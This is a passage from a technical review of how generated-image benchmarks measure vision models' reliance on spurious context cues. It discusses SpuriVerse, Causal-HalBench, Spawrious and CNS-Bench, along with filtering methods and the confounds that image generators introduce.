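Chance could still account for some of the 124 confirmed cues. With ten images per set, a 30-point difference is only three images. A model with a 50% chance of answering each image correctly, with or without the cue, would pass the threshold about 13% of the time. If three such models made independent errors, at least one would pass about 35% of the time. This is close to a worst case, since models that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong would pass much less often. The actual pass rate was 64%, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the confirmed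 cues. Testing each cue on a second set of images would show which effects appear again.

A more basic limitation is that Stable Diffusion generates the two sets separately, so they can differ in more than the cue. Adding an umbrella to the prompt may also produce a greyer sky, which makes "sunny" a less obvious answer. Human checks should catch the worst cases. Using ten images averages out random differences in composition, but not a difference that the word "umbrella" causes every time.

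The new object may also cover the main object or make it smaller. Adding an unrelated object of similar size to a third set of images would help measure this effect. It would also help to check which wrong answers the model gives, because the filter counts any wrong answer. A model that answers "rainy" when the umbrella appears is probably using the umbrella.

Even a perfect pair of images would show only that the cue affects the model's answer, not how the model came to rely on it. As the toothbrush example shows, reliance on an object doesn't prove that the training data contained a strong correlation.

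### Scores on the finished benchmark

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, all released by early 2025. The table shows seven of them. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same four source benchmarks.

| Model | Original photographs | Generated images with cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
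| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 27.1% | 43.3% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than random guessing on the original photographs, where the best score was 35.0%. Every photograph is in the benchmark because GPT-4o got it wrong, so other models that make similar errors will also score below chance. ImageNet-D's low scores had a similar cause.

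Yang and colleagues attribute the accuracy gap between these photographs and ordinary questions to the misleading cues, but selecting difficult questions also contributes to the gap. Accuracy on the generated images without the cue would be a better baseline, but it isn't in the results tables. Those images were also used in the selection, so a fair estimate would need new ones.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

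Asking models to reason step by step had mixed effects. On the original photographs, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 16.1% to 25.0%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's stayed at 37.9%, and Llama 3.2 11B's fell from 35.5% to 33.1%. Warning the models about misleading features and asking them to describe those features before answering raised accuracy more, to 41.9% for GPT-4o, 51.6% for Qwen and 50.0% for Llama.

With the warning, GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only about two points, and the other two models scored about the same as with the plain prompt, so the warning didn't just make the models reject whatever answer seemed obvious. In some cases, they must have been able to detect the relevant evidence but given it too little weight. Yang and colleagues still doubt that prompting alone can solve the problem, since the best score was only 11 points above chance.

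Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained on some of the cues and tested on others, using five random splits.

| Fine-tuning data | Original photographs, Llama | Original photographs, Qwen | Ordinary questions, Llama | Ordinary questions, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Original photographs | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
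| Generated images with cue | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

Fine-tuning on generated images more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on photographs with cues it had not trained on. Small differences in this table mean little, because each test split has only about 25 photographs. Without fine-tuning, Llama's score on the original photographs ranged from 25.3% to 41.6% across the paper's experiments. But gains of around 40 points are too large to be sampling error.

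Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring misleading cues and attending to the whole scene. They take the 14-to-17-point loss on ordinary questions as a sign that the models' usual performance depends partly on shortcuts. Another explanation is that the models learned to avoid the obvious answer. In both the fine-tuning images and the test photographs, the answer the cue suggests is always wrong, so this strategy would work well there and fail on ordinary questions.

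The generated images without cues could help to show whether a model has learned to look more carefully, in which case it should do well on them, or to avoid the obvious answer, in which case it should do badly. Fine-tuning on images with and without cues would also avoid rewarding a model for rejecting the obvious answer every time.

### Replacing an object in a real photograph

In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured models' reliance on co-occurring objects by replacing one object in a COCO photograph with one that rarely appears alongside another object in the scene. An image generator draws the new object inside a slightly enlarged outline of the original, leaving most of the picture unchanged. After removing poor results by hand, they had 1,387 edited versions of 757 photographs. They asked models whether particular objects were present, so that each question had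 only one valid answer.

If the generator replaces a keyboard on a desk with a banana and a model no longer recognizes the monitor beside it, the model may have been using the keyboard as a cue. Across nine models, accuracy on such remaining objects fell by 1.8 to 8.1 points, including 3.6 points for GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues also asked about absent objects that often accompany the replaced one, such as a computer mouse. Accuracy on these rose by 0.2 to 10.2 points after the edit because the models reported fewer objects that weren't there.

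Reliance on co-occurring objects would produce both changes, but so would a general tendency for models to answer "no" more often on edited images. Questions about absent objects unrelated to the replaced one would test this. The models also failed to report the new object in 6.8% to 29.3% of cases. Some of these failures may be due to poor drawing of the new object, which has no unedited version for comparison. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the editing can leave unnatural edges or damage neighbouring objects.

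Causal-HalBench finds drops of a few points, much smaller than the 30-point differences that SpuriVerse requires. SpuriVerse starts with errors and keeps only cases in which one cue has a large measured effect on the answer, whereas Causal-HalBench chooses objects by how often they appear together. The drops in Causal-HalBench are therefore a better guide to how much a typical co-occurring object affects these models.

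## What the image generator adds to the planted correlation

Changing "jungle" to "snow" in a prompt can also change how the dog looks. A generated benchmark may therefore contain correlations besides the planted one, in which case a drop in accuracy measures more than reliance on context.

### How errors can follow the snow without coming from the background

In the One-to-One Hard split of Spawrious, dachshunds appear on mountains in training and in snow at test time, while Labradors appear in snow in training. If Stable Diffusion draws dogs in snow smaller, furrier and less typical of their breed than dogs in other settings, even a classifier that ignored the background would do worse on dachshunds in snow.

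A smaller dog gives the classifier fewer pixels to identify it from, which should cause errors of all kinds. If the generator draws a dog that looks like another breed, the image has the wrong label. If one in ten "dachshunds in snow" is mislabeled this way, a classifier that identifies every dog correctly scores only 90% on that group.

Thick fur causes a subtler problem, because it becomes a clue to the breed during training. Say that 60% of dogs in snow have thick fur, compared with 10% elsewhere, whatever the breed. About 92% of the training Labradors are in snow, so 56% of them have thick fur, while only 10% of each other breed do. A thick-furred dog in the training set is then a Labrador with probability

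$$\frac{0.56}{0.56 + 3 \cdot 0.10} \approx 0.65$$

At test time, 60% of the dachshunds have thick fur, and a classifier that has learned to associate thick fur with Labradors will tend to misclassify them. These errors look the same as errors from relying on the snow, even though fur is part of the dog and not the context.

The Spawrious prompts prevent only some of this. They balance fur colour and pose across backgrounds, but a quarter of the prompts don't specify a colour. None specify coat length, and only the words "close up" influence how much of the frame the dog fills.

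### Evidence that generators mix object and context

Text-to-image models often fail on prompts that contradict the usual pairings. Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025), in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, trace this to associations learned in training. The prompt "a duck" almost always produces water, and "a polar bear" produces snow. When Huberman and colleagues asked for a woman writing with a dart, the model still drew a pen. In the attention maps, which show where each word influences the image, "writing" and "dart" both acted on the area around the hand, but "writing" dominated.

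If the generator adds a pond when prompted for a duck in a desert, the image keeps the familiar context and the test is too easy. If it draws a pen instead of a dart, the image has the wrong class.

Huberman and colleagues observe that the first denoising steps fix the layout and later steps can't revise it. When they introduced a snowman into a desert scene only after the first few steps, it came out smaller because the desert had already taken up the space. In an ordinary prompt, scenery and object compete for space from the first step, so a background could plausibly affect the size of a dog. However, many of the test prompts were chosen because they are contradictory or difficult, so the failures don't indicate how often a generator gets a dachshund in snow wrong.

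Newer models still have this problem. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open image generators on 113 prompts that combined rarely paired concepts, and on matching prompts with common pairings. A vision-language model scored each image from 0 to 1 for whether it showed both concepts in the right relationship. Every generator scored lower on the rare pairings, by 0.07 to 0.15. FLUX.2-dev, one of the best, scored 0.99 on the common pairings and 0.90 on the rare ones. The scoring model may itself be less accurate on unusual images, which could account for part of the drop.

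Lei and colleagues also tested prompts that change a law of nature and describe the visible result. Replacing the name of the object or attribute with a description raised the scores of all ten models, though usually by 0.06 or less. Names therefore seem to carry some unwanted associations, but avoiding the names removes only a small part of the problem.

More varied training data may not be enough to fix this. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in Diffusion Models and How to Fix Them*, report that standard conditional diffusion models don't keep attributes independent even when the training data include every combination, and that the problem is much worse when some combinations are missing. A generator trained on corgis in every kind of place might still draw them differently in each. Gaudi and colleagues propose adding a term that enforces independence to the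 training objective, but this requires retraining the generator. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) concludes, from tests on faces and brain scans, that text prompts alone are inadequate for changing a single attribute.

#### Measuring how often the object stops being the object

*CNS-Bench* provides a more direct measurement. It tests ImageNet classifiers on 100 classes under 14 changes of weather and style, such as heavy snow, fog and cartoon style. For each class and change, its developers trained a small set of extra weights for Stable Diffusion 2.0, called a LoRA adapter. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights, the altered generator uses

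$$\theta^* = \theta + s \cdot \theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

and a larger $s$ gives more snow. The adapter stays off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, so that the layout changes little.

The developers collected images with added snow or cartoon style to find out when an object stops belonging to its class. They started from 2,966 cases that were acceptable without either. They used classifiers and a text-matching check to approve the easy images, and two people labelled each of the roughly 2,700 others.

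| Strength $s$ | Images still clearly in the class | Share of 2,966 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,955 | 99.6% |
| 1 | 2,906 | 98.0% |
| 1.5 | 2,740 | 92.4% |
| 2 | 2,498 | 84.2% |
| 2.5 | 2,110 | 71.1% |

At the highest strength, 29% of the objects no longer clearly belonged to their class, although the developers had asked only for snow or a cartoon style. Without filtering, a classifier's accuracy could drop by many points at that strength even if it didn't rely on context. The figures combine results for snow and cartoon style, which changes the object on purpose, and the higher strengths probably go beyond what an ordinary prompt would produce. The 2% at strength 1 may be closer to the effect of simply asking for snow.

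### When the class name produces the wrong object

The mismatch between generated objects and ImageNet's photographs, which affects D3S, can make a harmless background seem to cause a large drop in accuracy. *Dataset Interfaces* reports that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 recognized only 2% of the images that Stable Diffusion generated from "a photo of a plate in the grass". This was mostly because Stable Diffusion's plates were nearly always empty, with or without grass, while ImageNet's usually have food on them.

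To generate plates like ImageNet's, the researchers used a technique called textual inversion. It leaves the generator's weights unchanged and learns a new "word" for each class, in the form of a vector $v_c$ that can stand in a prompt where the class name would go:

$$v_c = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, v) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is a training photograph of class $c$, $\epsilon$ is the noise added to it, and $x_t$ is the noisy photograph at step $t$. The generator's estimate of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta$, depends on a prompt containing $v$. The best word is the one that most helps the generator reconstruct photographs of that class.

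With the learned word for "plate", accuracy fell only from 90% without grass to 75% with it. When the researchers used the same word to generate empty plates, accuracy was 6%, close to the original 2%. They also photographed real plates, with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and confirmed that emptiness caused the low accuracy.

The classifier was relying on food, an object that co-occurs with plates, rather than on the background under test. A baseline from the same generator would have exposed the mistake, because the prompt "a photo of a plate" also produces empty plates.

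*CNS-Bench* compared learned words with class names across 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Using learned words raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 68% to 74% on generated images with no added weather or style. It also lowered the Fréchet inception distance to ImageNet, a measure of how much two sets of images differ, from 33.8 to 27.1, so the generated images were closer to ImageNet but still differed from it.

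A word learned from photographs of an object also captures whatever usually surrounds the object in them, such as food. This helps when the aim is to add grass and change nothing else, but it could undermine a test that needs the object without those surroundings.

The match with ImageNet matters less for Spawrious because its training and test images come from the same generator. If Stable Diffusion drew the same slightly wrong dachshund against every background, the classifier could learn that version. A problem arises if the dachshund's appearance changes with the background, which a learned word doesn't rule out.

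### What filtering catches, and what it distorts

Lynch and colleagues check the captions for the word "dog", which catches empty landscapes but not a beagle generated from a dachshund prompt. Any such label errors could be more common on some backgrounds than on others, which would make some groups look harder to classify than they are.

A common stricter check uses CLIP to compare the image with a caption that names the class. *Dataset Interfaces* rejects an image if its similarity to the class caption is lower than that of 80% of ImageNet's photographs of the class. It uses a second threshold to check for the requested background. The filter passed 92.6% of images with no background specified, 80.3% for grass and 62.9% for the beach. Crowdworkers confirmed that filtering increased the share of images showing the right object and the requested change.

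The class check is set so that a fifth of real photographs would fail it, but only 7.4% of the images generated without a specified background failed. Generated objects may be more typical than photographed ones, at least by CLIP's standards, which fits the high scores on the unfiltered ImageNet-D images. The filter makes the remaining objects more typical still, and it rejects more images on the beach than in the grass. Objects that pass the filter on a background with more rejections may be unusually easy to recognize, which would hide some reliance on context.

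Human labels in *CNS-Bench* showed that filtering by CLIP's text comparison alone removed 90% of the images in which the object no longer belonged to its class, but also 36% of the good ones. Many of those good images were difficult, so removing them made the drop in accuracy look smaller than it was.

The developers instead built a filter that combines two text comparisons with two image comparisons, which measure how closely the altered image resembles its unaltered version. It discards any image that fails at least two of the four checks. The filter removed 88% of the bad images and only 12% of the good ones, and the drop in accuracy on the filtered images was close to the drop on images that people had labelled. When people checked 300 images from the finished benchmark, they found three that didn't show the class. The developers warn that the method doesn't eliminate all confounders,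 so a failure isn't always due to the intended change.

In a careful human check of generated images, the labelers aren't told what each image is supposed to show. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, had two people label each image this way and kept it only if both gave the intended answer. They were testing models on altered images, such as a diamond-shaped stop sign. They used the same generator to make the ordinary images, so the comparison wasn't between photographs and generated pictures.

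To estimate how often Spawrious images show the wrong breed, annotators could name each dog's breed with the background masked, so that snow, for example, couldn't influence their answers. Labeling 200 images from each of the 24 groups would take 4,800 labels per annotator. If 5% of a group's images showed the wrong breed, the estimate for that group would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

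### Traces of the generator as a shortcut

Generators also leave small traces in their images that a classifier can learn to detect. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) examines what happens when researchers balance a biased set of photographs by adding generated images. The Waterbirds training set, for example, has 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds on water, so adding 873 generated landbirds would make the classes equal there. But every generated image with water would then show a landbird, while 85% of the original images with water show a waterbird. A network that can detect the generator's traces can combine them with the background to predict the class.

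Qraitem and colleagues prove that, if the original data are biased in this way and the two sources are distinguishable, no choice of added images removes the link between the class and the combination of background and source. They instead train first on a balanced generated set and then on the real photographs, so the two sources are never mixed in the same training stage. Across three datasets, this raised worst-group accuracy by up to 20 points over the best earlier methods.

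The theorem doesn't apply to Spawrious because every image in it is generated, though traces of the generator could still matter if they differed between backgrounds or breeds. The problem is more relevant to methods that add generated images to Waterbirds, such as DDB, which generates new waterbirds in forests. But a network that recognized waterbirds on land only by these traces would fail on the original test images, so DDB's worst-group accuracy of about 90% makes heavy reliance on them unlikely.

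Editing can also damage the features that define a class. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) used image generators to add camouflage to photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle. When they asked for camouflage netting on one of the vehicles, one result had an enlarged barrel and another had no barrel. They removed such images because a detector might learn features that exist only in edited pictures.

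Training with edited images from the better of the two generators still raised the detection score on real camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9 out of 100, without lowering it on uncamouflaged ones. A detector can therefore learn something from edited images that applies to photographs, but the score doesn't measure whether it also learned the generator's traces. Stein and colleagues tried blurring the weaker generator's images and passing them through a second diffusion model, but neither led to a consistent improvement.

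### What the existing results rule out

One argument in defence of Spawrious is that classifiers do very well when the correlation holds. All six methods Lynch and colleagues tested scored 98% to 99% on new images with the training pairing, whereas ERM with a ResNet-50 scored 71.3% on the One-to-One Hard test set. If the images were generally poor or the labels often random, accuracy on images with the training pairing would be lower too.

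In the one-to-one splits, high accuracy is weak evidence that the generated dogs are the right breeds. The background alone identifies the breed in 92% of the images, so the classifier needs the dog's appearance only for the other 8%, which use the shared background. It could misclassify an eighth to a quarter of those dogs and still have an overall error rate of 1% to 2%.

The many-to-many splits provide better evidence because each background leaves two possible breeds. A score of 98% means the network can tell those two apart by the dog, at least on the training backgrounds. In both cases, the score doesn't show whether the network can recognize dachshunds in snow, which it sees only at test time.

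In Lynch and colleagues' results on One-to-One Hard, the most common confusion was labelling dachshunds as Labradors, which is the error a classifier relying on snow would make. Small or badly drawn dogs would not by themselves explain why the errors follow the training backgrounds. However, the pattern doesn't show whether the classifier relied on snow or thick fur, since both point to Labradors. It would also appear if the generator made dachshunds in snow look like Labradors.

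Measuring the gain from swapping backgrounds can separate these explanations better. Roder and Schweighofer's background-swapping method did best on Waterbirds without minority groups, where the birds never change. In a generated dataset, placing the training dogs on other backgrounds breaks the link between snow and Labradors but leaves the Labradors' fur as it was. If accuracy on the unchanged test images rises, the way the generator drew the dogs can't have caused all the earlier errors. Most of such a gain would probably come from breaking the link with the background, although more varied training images might also help in other ways. The remaining errors could come from fur, wrong breeds or imperfect swapping.

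### Controls that would separate the causes

Lynch and colleagues' main experiments don't include a network trained on equal numbers of images from every group. Suppose such a network recognized 90% of dachshunds in snow, while a network trained with the planted correlation recognized 70% of them and 98% of dachshunds on mountains. The planted correlation would account for 20 points of the 28-point gap between the two backgrounds, and the remaining eight would suggest that dachshunds in snow are harder to recognize. Both networks should train on the same number of images, since otherwise the amount of data could explain part of the difference.

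Balanced training removes the link between fur and breed along with the link between snow and breed, so it can't tell which of them did the harm. For that, researchers would have to swap backgrounds under fixed dogs at test time. They could cut out dachshunds from mountain and snow images and paste each onto new scenes of both kinds. Every test image would then have a seam, including those where the dog stays on its original type of background. With invented scores for a network trained on One-to-One Hard, the results might look like this:

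| | Pasted onto mountains | Pasted onto snow |
|---|---|---|
| Dachshund drawn on a mountain | 97% | 76% |
| Dachshund drawn in snow | 90% | 68% |

Moving a dog from a mountain background to a snow background lowers the score by 21 or 22 points, which is the effect of the background. Using a dog that the generator drew in snow lowers it by seven or eight points, which is the effect of the changed dog. The two effects aren't perfectly separated, because a dog taken from a snow scene keeps the scene's bluish light and any snow on its coat.

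Repeating the benchmark with a second generator, using the same prompts and splits, would test whether the results depend on quirks of Stable Diffusion v1.4. If ERM lost a similar amount of accuracy and confused the same breeds, one generator's quirks probably wouldn't explain the results. But two generators trained on similar web photographs could both tend to draw furrier dogs in snow, so the test with fixed dogs would still be needed.
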